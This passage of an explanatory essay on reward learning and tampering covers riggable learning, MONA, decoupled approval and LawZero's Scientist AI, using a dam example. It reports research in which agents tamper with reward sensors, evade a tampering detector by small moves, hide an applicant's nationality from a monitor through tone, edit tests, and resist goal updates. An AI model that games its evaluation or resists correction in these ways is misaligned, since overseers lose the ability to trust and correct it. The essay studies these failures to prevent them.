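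$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where μ ranges over the ways the world might be. The world settles how likely each goal is to be the right one, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in.

Now suppose the parents' answers are independent, like two coin tosses. The child still has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it cannot push the result towards banking. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process unriggable. Let R̄(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of R̄,

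$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar{R}(h),$$

is the same for every policy π.

The child can still influence the result. In the world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. Both would have to be right in the same world, which is impossible, so the goal there is decided by the child's choice of parent and not by any fact about the world.

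In the last case, the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Asking the mother earns 10 and asking the father earns 1, so the child asks the mother. The process is riggable because its expected conclusion depends on what the child does. The survey at the dam is riggable in the same way.

An agent with a riggable process may even accept a loss that no goal could justify. Suppose the child loses 1 by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, although asking the father would have avoided the loss in either case. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that for every riggable process there is some relabelling of the goals under which the agent does.

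### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggable processes can go badly wrong in another way. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and its goal is supposed to be that its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two goals without swapping the sides. "White wins" and "black wins" each remain 50% likely to become its goal, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the goals, because it then has to make its opponent win, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

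Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that produces the same observations and the same average reward function after every history. In the example with independent parents, the constructed goals are strange mixtures of the two rewards. If both parents would say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

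The averages match, so the best behaviour does too, and the reconstructed chess agent would still lose on purpose. Being uninfluenceable stops an agent from changing its goal, but the designers must also connect that goal to the world sensibly.

### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone wrote on a paper in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change what that reward was. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the paper itself. If we instead specify the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, forging the paper is useless again, because a forgery carries no information about that reward.

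To apply this generally, designers choose a default policy π₀ and define the goal in each world as the one the agent would have learned by following π₀:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

At the dam, the controller could pursue the scores that residents would have given if it had only repeated last year's gate settings.

The researchers tested the idea in a small grid. Money lay one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father stood one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money gave a banker a reward of 10, reaching the stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1, and every move reduced the reward by 0.1. A standard agent took its goal from the first parent it met, and until then gave each goal a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the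 correct goal.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's plan | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
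| The same answer, not known in advance | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks across the grid to hear an answer it can already predict, because its process counts only answers it has received. In the second row, it avoids both parents because either would tell it to become a doctor. The second failure is more worrying. A controller that expected bad news from the lower town could likewise delay surveying it and keep using the scores it had.

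The counterfactual agent does well partly because the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct. If the father had been the better judge, the agent would have been certain of the wrong goal and pursued it.

### What the agent can tamper with

Learning from a convenient street is only one way an agent can affect its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to find the others. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. In a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, the agent can have this goal only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through the event, to the reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

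The town wants the agent at the dam to affect its score by operating the gates, which change the river. The agent could also affect the score through the desirability model's code, the answers that train the model, or the gauges that supply its inputs. Tampering with the answers may not look like an attack. *REALab* gives the example of an automated assistant whose user becomes dependent on addictive games. The user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, so the assistant's ratings rise.

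Engineers can also protect the evaluator by isolating or encrypting it. Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences, so they look for designs that give the agent no incentive to try.

They illustrate these designs with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function is corrected if the agent passes the user, but the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. A standard reinforcement-learning agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

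### Scoring the future with today's model

One remedy is for the agent to evaluate every predicted future with the reward function it has now. In symbols, a standard agent at time k maximises the first of these sums and the redesigned agent the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_k),$$

where θₜ stands for the reward function installed at time t. This cuts the link from tomorrow's function to the value of today's plan. A controller that considers installing a model that gives every state a million points has to judge the plan by this morning's model, which sees only a neglected river. The reservoir's planner works this way if it applies the current desirability model to every state it predicts.

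Whether an agent has a reason to resist an update depends on what it assumes about its own later decisions. Suppose the council intends to raise the score for living trout in spring. A controller that anticipates this change expects to release water that it now wants to keep, so it has a reason to prevent the update. In the grid, this kind of agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A controller that plans as though its current scores will never change has no reason to resist the update, and in the grid this kind of agent collects diamonds as intended. But it also has no reason to prepare for the update, so it might let the trout die in March.

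Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Engineers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Earlier analyses of two standard algorithms suggest that some versions of SARSA take future changes to the function into account, while Q-learning tends to ignore them.

Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If residents used the published scores to decide where to live, the controller could have a reason to change a score to make them move. The function must also score states of the river without scoring future versions of itself. If the agent takes updates into account, we must also assume that the function contains no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function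 just to learn from the user's reaction.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, draws a closely related distinction between maximising a signal and maximising a function of observations. An agent that maximises a reward signal can do so by seizing the reward channel and making it deliver a high number. An agent that maximises a function of observations applies its own function to the observations it predicts, so a high number in the channel counts only if that function values it. This removes the simplest motive for tampering. Demski still thinks that either learning the function or writing it by hand is likely to cause trouble.

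### Fake diamonds and real beliefs

A reward function that depends on observations can give the wrong reward when those observations are wrong. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. Its reward function counts the diamonds it appears to see in the goal area, so the agent covers the lens with pictures and walks there. This plan would still score highly under the current reward function, because it leaves that function unchanged.

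One of two remedies that Everitt and colleagues discuss is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations, and gives no reward once the agent has visited the squares that supply the pictures. Such a function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. But the obvious function of this kind rewards only one exact sequence of moves, and anyone who can write down that sequence could program the agent to follow it.

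The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to score what the agent believes about the world. A controller that replays yesterday's picture of a dry road still believes that the lower town is under water, because it needs accurate beliefs to predict the river. The faked picture therefore does not affect the score. However, the desirability model must read those beliefs correctly, which brings back the problems of eliciting latent knowledge and of carrying scores over to a new world model.

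### Reward as evidence

An agent can also treat reward as evidence about what people want. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) develops this idea to prevent wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The proposed agent assumes that people have a fixed utility function, tries to learn it from the rewards, and then tries to satisfy it.

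That assumption alone is not enough. To adapt their example to the dam, suppose the controller is two-thirds sure that residents would hate to see the reservoir drained (a score of −1) and one-third sure that they would love it (+1). Leaving the water alone scores 0 either way. Draining it averages −1/3, so the controller should leave it. But the controller could drain the reservoir and also jam the approval meter at +1. A reading of +1 beside an empty reservoir fits only the belief that residents love it empty. The controller would become certain of this from evidence it had rigged, so it can expect a score of 1 from draining the water.

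Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint on actions. The agent predicts the next reading in two ways. Its model of the physical world gives B(r | s), the probability of reading r in state s. Its beliefs about what people want imply another probability, C(r | s). The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reading r and every state s that the action might lead to. With the meter jammed, B gives a reading of +1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3, so the constraint rules the action out. For the actions that remain, the value reduces to

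$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} P(s \mid a)\,P(u)\,u(s),$$

where u ranges over the possible utility functions. The reading no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. It can still learn from honest readings. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

In a toy experiment, agents chose among 20 states, which combined five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor (accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at +3). A standard reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The constrained agent chose only from states that passed the test, and under most settings all of those states had accurate sensors.

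The designers have to supply prior beliefs about utility functions, and these beliefs must agree with the agent's predictions wherever the sensor is sound. Everitt and Hutter suggest fitting them to a few states that are known to be free of tampering. Two states were enough for their ten utility functions and seven levels of reward. But the method needs at least one such state for every seven utility functions, so a million candidate functions would require more than 140,000 states. The proof also covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward, whereas the controller acts every morning.

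### Feedback on an action not taken

Decoupled approval, in which the operator rates an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out, needs no prior over utility functions. The algorithm of Uesato and colleagues adjusts the policy in proportion to

$$(\delta + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k),$$

where k is the action the operator rates, δ is the honest rating, and c is the amount that tampering adds, which their proof assumes is the same for every action the operator might rate. Because the agent draws its own action independently of k, the c term averages to zero. A bonus that goes to every action alike would have to make them all more likely at once, and probabilities always add up to one.

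The researchers tested this in REALab, where the distance between two movable blocks in a simulated room represents the feedback. An agent can collect apples as intended or push the blocks apart to record a better score. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than a fixed amount.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
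|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two algorithms) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (the same two algorithms) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% presumably comes from accidental bumps. The best decoupled agent did no worse.

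The detector flagged 98% of all episodes from a tampering agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being flagged.

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. The standard agent planned for later rewards, whereas the approval agents maximised only the rating of their next action. They tampered when they came across a block, but didn't look for one.

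Decoupled approval requires supervisors who can judge the long-term effects of an action they will never see carried out. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards made these judgements, and a resident would be far less able to make them. The assumption that all ratings change equally is also too strong for many real settings, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. If the controller distributes a leaflet praising night releases, the ratings of night releases rise but those of other actions do not.

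### Planning one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, made short-sightedness the main defence. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the agent picks the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\,[\,r(s,a) + A(s,a)\,],$$

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer considers worthwhile.

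Suppose an agent could move a gauge to higher ground on Monday to make a flood on Tuesday look harmless. With ordinary training, the high score on Tuesday would reinforce the move. Under MONA, the reward for the move depends only on how the overseer judges it on Monday, and the overseer sees no point in moving the gauge. In terms of causal diagrams, the agent has an incentive to control its current state and reward but not later ones. It still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good.

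Two of the experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Its tests earned reward for being correct, even if they covered very little. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs scored highly but did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, the model wrote better programs, though its measured score was lower. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in how they credited them to earlier steps.

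In the other, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and raised doubts about an English applicant with the same figures. The monitor rarely flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

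These are some of the clearest demonstrations that reinforcement learning can teach language models to undermine their own evaluation. The coding models that Redwood Research trained also learned to pass by editing their tests, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, points to 2024 experiments in which models progressed from flattering users to tampering with their rewards. Researchers usually build the opportunity to tamper into such experiments, so the results show what training can teach but provide little evidence of how often models learn such behavior elsewhere. In the programming experiment, the researchers had prompted the model to perform badly at first so that training had something to improve.

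MONA fails if the approval depends on what the action leads to. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and its result served as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing its results, much as a predictor without goals must train without regard to the consequences of its predictions. This limits the earlier advice to give the evaluator its own gauges. If their readings determine the approval for earlier actions, the controller again has a reason to plan around them.

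MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that checks for the expected tests and prints the expected answers. An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a brilliant plan that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such an agent would have found AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at first. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring is usually enough. They expect MONA to become more useful once people can no longer follow what an AI is doing.

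How well the agent does its task also depends on how good the approval is. In the third MONA experiment, an agent in a grid should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera with a box and pushing in two. In the released data for a neural-network version, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes. MONA with ideal approval led to no cheating, and to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of episodes. Heath replaced the ideal approval with classifiers that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best run also had no cheating, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have trained long enough to learn either the task or the cheat.

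### Keeping the goal open to correction

The town wants a controller that cannot influence its own goal, but this conflicts with the town's wish to correct the goal when it finds a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can affect the people. To make the process uninfluenceable, the engineers have to settle in advance what counts as evidence about the goal. This includes defining "resident" and "asking" precisely, because the machine would benefit from a loose definition.

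Any mistake in those definitions is then hard to repair. Suppose the controller tries a new kind of release that kills the trout, and residents respond by raising the trout's score. If the controller pursues the scores people would have given under last year's gate settings, it can ignore this correction, because under those settings the trout would have lived and residents would have had no reason to raise the score. It would still accept a change of mind that would have happened under those settings too.

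An agent that learns directly about a fixed utility function can ignore corrections for a different reason. The agent never observes the true utility, so its designers have to specify how people's feedback depends on what they want, and the agent cannot check whether the designers got this right. If the designers assumed that residents always give calm and consistent ratings, the controller may dismiss a furious phone call as noise. Such an agent also has an incentive to seek more information about its goal. This is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could lead the agent to interrogate people by force.

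They suggest that the agent learn its goal by an uninfluenceable process, but plan as though nobody will ever change that process. If the learning starts to cause trouble, the council can switch it off and fix the scores as they stand, and the controller has no reason to stop them. The controller also has no reason to keep the switch working, so the council would have to maintain it.

Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some processes could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify. At the dam, the town could come closer to such a process through ordinary administration. The council could fix the date of each survey in advance, draw the streets by lot, and have its own staff ask the questions. The controller could no longer choose whom to ask, but it would still control how much water people had in their cellars when the surveyor called.

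## Using a predictor without goals as the evaluator

Even if the town keeps the controller away from its surveys, an evaluator capable enough to judge the controller's plans might have goals of its own. Developers usually train capable systems to imitate people and then to win people's approval. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks both steps can give an AI goals that nobody chose. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a system that only estimates what is true. LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is the most developed current attempt to build an evaluator that is not an agent.

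### Facts and records of who said what

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so if the claim that the Earth is flat appears often enough in its training data, the model will tend to repeat it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a different way to use the same text, in which measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter the training data as facts, and everything else enters as a record of who said what, where and when. If an operator writes "The dam is sound" in the dam's log, the training data will include the statement that the operator wrote this on 3 May, which is true even if the dam has a crack.

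LawZero wants to train a network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement is true. For a statement y in a context x, the ideal answer is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where Dₙ is a fixed set of n training records and P₀ is a broad set of starting beliefs that favours simple explanations. This is what someone would believe after updating those beliefs correctly on every record.

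Few records state facts directly, so the Predictor would get little training in judging whether claims are true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the system to consider the truth of each recorded claim as one possible reason somebody made it. A sound dam would explain the log entry, but so would an operator who never inspected the dam. A second component, the Explainer, proposes such explanations, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. The engineers can then ask whether the dam is sound, instead of what an operator would say about it.

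This partly addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but the network could still represent facts that it cannot put into words. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) argues that, with enough data and computation, people could trust the Predictor's confident answers, but it might still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. Asked which part of the plan might be hard, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of unobserved statements would drift during training. For example, "the dam is sound" might come to mean something slightly different from what the engineers intended.

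### Training that ignores consequences

Even an accurate predictor might have a reason to interfere with the world. LawZero's example is a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to predict the results correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly on purpose.

The design tries to prevent this by keeping the training signal independent of the effects of the Predictor's answers, a property LawZero calls consequence-invariance. Training compares a forecast of Tuesday's flood with what the fixed records support, never with what the river does after the town hears the forecast. Tuesday's gauge readings can still go into the training data for a later version.

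The rule also covers how developers choose between versions. If a company replaced a Predictor because customers disliked its answers, it would be selecting for the consequences of those answers. Most companies develop products this way, so the rule would constrain business decisions as well as the training code.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal test, which swaps possible futures that the starting beliefs treat as equally likely. A predictor passes if its answers swap in the same way. To see what this rules out, suppose the reservoir's level moves up or down by a centimetre a day, and published forecasts slightly affect which way it goes. Let z be the level relative to its normal mark and b(z) the upward push that the forecasts give. If the world looks the same when up and down are exchanged, a predictor that passes must satisfy

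$$b(-z) = -b(z),$$

so b(0) = 0. A predictor that was steering the level towards 50 centimetres above normal would push upwards at the normal mark, so it would fail. But one that was steering towards the normal mark itself would push down from above and up from below, and would pass. The test can therefore miss a goal that happens to be symmetrical.

The ideal answers provably pass the test, but a real network will fail it through ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat the swapped versions alike. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

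### The harm threshold

A surrounding program, the scaffold, releases or withholds each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a listed harm if it releases the answer, and the probability of the same harm if it releases nothing. If the first estimate exceeds the second by at least a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

In LawZero's illustration, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a dangerous substance. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause one of the listed harms, so the scaffold returns no prediction. The illustration gives no figure for the risk of withholding the prediction.

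The 2026 paper measures the increase in log-odds. With H for the listed harm, the increase is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and negative values count as zero. If the risk of staying silent in LawZero's illustration were 1%, the increase would be about 3.7. This scale is very sensitive to rare harms. Going from a risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds 2.3, while going from 30% to 50% adds only 0.8. A threshold of 1 would block the first and allow the second, so the engineers would need to set it with common harms in mind too.

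The same check can apply to actions, such as the controller's gate settings, but comparing them with doing nothing can let a dangerous action pass. On the storm morning, doing nothing means leaving the gates closed, which has a 30% chance of flooding the lower town. A plan to hold the water adds no risk to that, so it passes. Bengio and colleagues say that their analysis assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that an agent would need a cautious default action instead. If the default were to release half the water, with a 0.1% risk of flooding, holding would add about 6 and the check would block it. But in a drought, the same default would waste the town's drinking water. The engineers would need a default that depends on the weather, and choosing one is much of what they wanted the controller to do.

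Small risks can also accumulate. If each morning's decision raised the log-odds of a flood by 0.01 and these effects added up, a 1% risk would grow to about 28% in a year, even though no single decision came near the threshold. The paper suggests setting a total risk budget for a fixed period and dividing it among the decisions.

### Two safety bounds

Bengio and collaborators published an earlier safety result in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025). It concerns an idealised reasoner that has a list of theories about the world and updates their probabilities exactly as evidence arrives. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a set of notes on the result, explains that the bound holds at all times at once and does not require the observations to be independent. It works because the true theory is unlikely ever to look very improbable. The chance that its probability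 ever falls to δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of harm from an action a therefore always satisfies

$$P(H \mid a, \tau^{*}) \le \max_{\tau:\; P(\tau \mid D)\, \ge\, \delta P_0(\tau^{*})} P(H \mid a, \tau),$$

where τ* is the true theory and D is the evidence so far.

Suppose the true theory of the dam starts with a probability of 1%, and the engineers choose δ = 5%. They then have to consider every theory with a probability of at least 1 in 2,000 and act on the most alarming one. If one of these theories predicts that the dam will crack in cold weather, the guardrail might forbid a full reservoir all winter. The engineers also have to guess the true theory's starting probability, and the bound fails if the true theory is not on the list.

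No real network can update a complete list of theories exactly. The 2026 paper asks whether training an approximate Predictor is likely to produce a dangerous one. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. The paper then groups Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and proves that at every step of training

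$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction in any band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines, because the assumptions do most of the work. One is that C has some finite value, and the bound is useful only if C is small. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because training never rewards consequences, so it has no direct reason to favour dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that all fit together. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to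 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error of this kind, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

An occasional underestimate of harm would not be enough for a harmful plan to succeed, since the guardrail would block the next harmful message. Bengio makes a similar argument about Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game needs about 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs still find winning strategies because their training rewards winning. So the rarity of a dangerous behaviour protects people only if nothing in training rewards that behaviour.

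The errors may also be far from independent. A single misconception, such as that words cannot hurt a healthy person, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 had this misconception, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues describe their figure as illustrative, and their theorem does not require independence. But their argument depends on such misconceptions being rare, and the example gives little reason to believe they are.

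Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The bound also measures danger by what the training data supports. If the records contain no sign of the crack, even a perfect Predictor may approve a full reservoir. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits the argument to hidden goals in the Predictor and excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and agents built on top of the Predictor. This leaves out much of what could go wrong at a dam, where one honest mistake during a storm could flood the lower town.

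### A veto does not rank good futures

A desirability model scores the full reservoir 100, the half-full one 80 and the flood −1000. A guardrail with "the lower town floods" on its list can block plans that are likely to lead to the flood, but it can't rank the other two outcomes. A controller that never improved on the default action would pass every check.

The engineers could add "the trout die" to the list. But the controller would then need a rule for how much drinking water to give up to save a trout, and a list of forbidden outcomes does not contain one. They could add many grades of harm, each with its own threshold, but that would amount to writing a desirability model by hand.

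A veto does have the advantage of requiring less agreement. Most residents would put a flooded street on the list, even if they disagreed about the trout. Errors in the relative scores of two harmless outcomes also do not matter if the guardrail never uses those scores.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues let the designers describe it in ordinary language, and the Predictor can account for several readings of the description. Suppose a plan is certain to leave five centimetres of water in the lower town, and the Predictor assigns a 40% probability to the designers counting this as a flood. The estimated chance of harm is then 40%, which would probably block the plan. This is a sensible way to handle vague words, though it may make the controller very cautious if the description is badly written.

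The paper leaves open whether the designers have listed the right harms. It says that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. When asked where human values would enter the system, Bengio answered that defining right and wrong should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one. The town therefore still has to argue about whose judgement counts, although it could start with a much shorter list of questions.

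### Predicting what the town would approve

The Predictor could also help rank outcomes, because statements about people's preferences can be true or false. The 2026 paper gives "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" as a valid statement. LawZero also says that the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle, even though it does not care about the principle. The engineers could ask the Predictor how likely it is that most residents would prefer the half-full reservoir to the full one after seeing an accurate account of both outcomes.

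An answer of 80% means that the Predictor is 80% sure that most residents would approve, not that 80% of them would. A 51% majority could therefore get a score of 99% if the Predictor were sure enough of it. To learn how strongly people feel, the engineers could return to the earlier question about gambles and ask the Predictor for the highest chance of a flood that a typical resident would accept to have a full reservoir instead of a half-full one. Even if it wrongly answered 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 55, so that the flood scored −700 instead of −1000, releasing the water would still be the better plan on the storm morning.

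This would turn the Predictor into a desirability model, with some advantages over asking an ordinary language model. The Predictor's training would not reward answers that please the user. It could also report how uncertain it is about what the residents want, so the engineers could see where a survey is worth the money.

The Predictor would still have to learn about people mostly from what they say, so the wording of the question matters. Answering "What would residents choose after seeing both films?" means predicting behaviour, which the engineers can sometimes check. To answer "What do residents really want?", the Predictor has to separate wants from mistakes. Its starting beliefs favour simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this preference is not enough to separate the two.

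The engineers would also need special access. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose in *The Scientist AI* that a public version of the predictor should refuse questions about how agents would behave, so that people can't use it to imitate experts with dangerous knowledge. The same ban might cover questions about what residents would choose.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose the town asks how likely its taps are to run dry this month. If the Predictor announces 10%, people use water normally and the chance is 10%. If it announces 90%, people fill their bathtubs and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a predictor free to pick either would be choosing how likely the taps are to run dry.

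LawZero's reply is to have the Predictor answer only hypothetical questions, such as how likely a shortage would be if the announcement were 10%. An announcement q is consistent if

$$q = P(\text{shortage} \mid \text{the town hears } q).$$

The scaffold looks for values that satisfy this condition and chooses between them using a written rule that people can inspect. Here it could announce 10%, because that leads to less harm.

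Sometimes no announcement is consistent. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more for a water shortage would make people save water, reducing the chance to 10%, while any lower forecast would leave it at 90%. Every announcement would then be wrong by at least 40 percentage points, and the scaffold would have to choose the least inaccurate one or make no announcement.

This is a good answer to the worry about hidden steering, because it moves the choice into a rule the council can read and change. The influence remains, and the council still has to decide which self-fulfilling future it prefers. The hypothetical answers also have to be accurate, but nobody observes what would have followed the announcements the scaffold did not make. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

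### Turning the predictor into an agent

A short program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible gate setting is to win the residents' approval, then apply the setting with the highest probability. The combined system would be an agent, even though the Predictor has no goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio agreed that this is easy to do and said he intends to do it, because companies want agents. He argues that putting the goals in code that people can audit is safer than letting them arise inside a network.

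But the reservoir planner's goal is already explicit. The remaining danger is that it searches for plans that the evaluator scores wrongly, and Bengio recognises the same danger in his own design. A clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail misjudges, much as people find prompts that trick chatbots. Part of his answer is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject any action it cannot judge well. This helps only if those estimates are accurate where the Predictor's answers are poor. If the Predictor is confidently wrong about an unusual release schedule, it will also overestimate how reliable its answer is.

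Bengio also wants to train the agent in a way that preserves the Predictor's guarantees, but the 2026 result does not cover agents trained this way. The scaffold also cannot protect against someone who removes it. Bengio acknowledged in the same interview that a person who wanted AIs to replace humanity could take off the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.

### Cost and evidence so far

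The safety argument requires the Predictor to start from random settings, so it cannot be an existing language model with extra training. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of the leading systems would cost billions. Bengio replies that the method can use the same networks, data and training techniques as current models and need not cost more than they do. But somebody would still have to pay for a second system on that scale. Critics also worry that the Predictor will arrive too late to matter. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of the system.

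Bengio thinks the finished system might be more capable than current ones. Wiblin doubted this because AI companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that the companies are too absorbed in short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics. These reasons may explain why the companies had not tried the method, but they are not evidence that it works.

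So far, the case is almost entirely theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that sorts facts from claims must achieve but doesn't provide one, and its accuracy results assume ever more data and computation. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no test of a trained Predictor. The only experiment listed there used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. This raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is in training, but doesn't show whether a Predictor would be honest.

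According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. Some useful tests could come sooner. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further with their method. The resulting model would lack the full safety argument but could show whether the method improves its answers. They also propose checking whether a system distinguishes a claim from a report of that claim, and whether its answers stay consistent under translation and rewording. At the dam, the engineers could compare the system's estimates for "the dam is sound" and "the operator says the dam is sound", then send someone to look for the crack.

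## Limiting how hard the agent optimises the learned score

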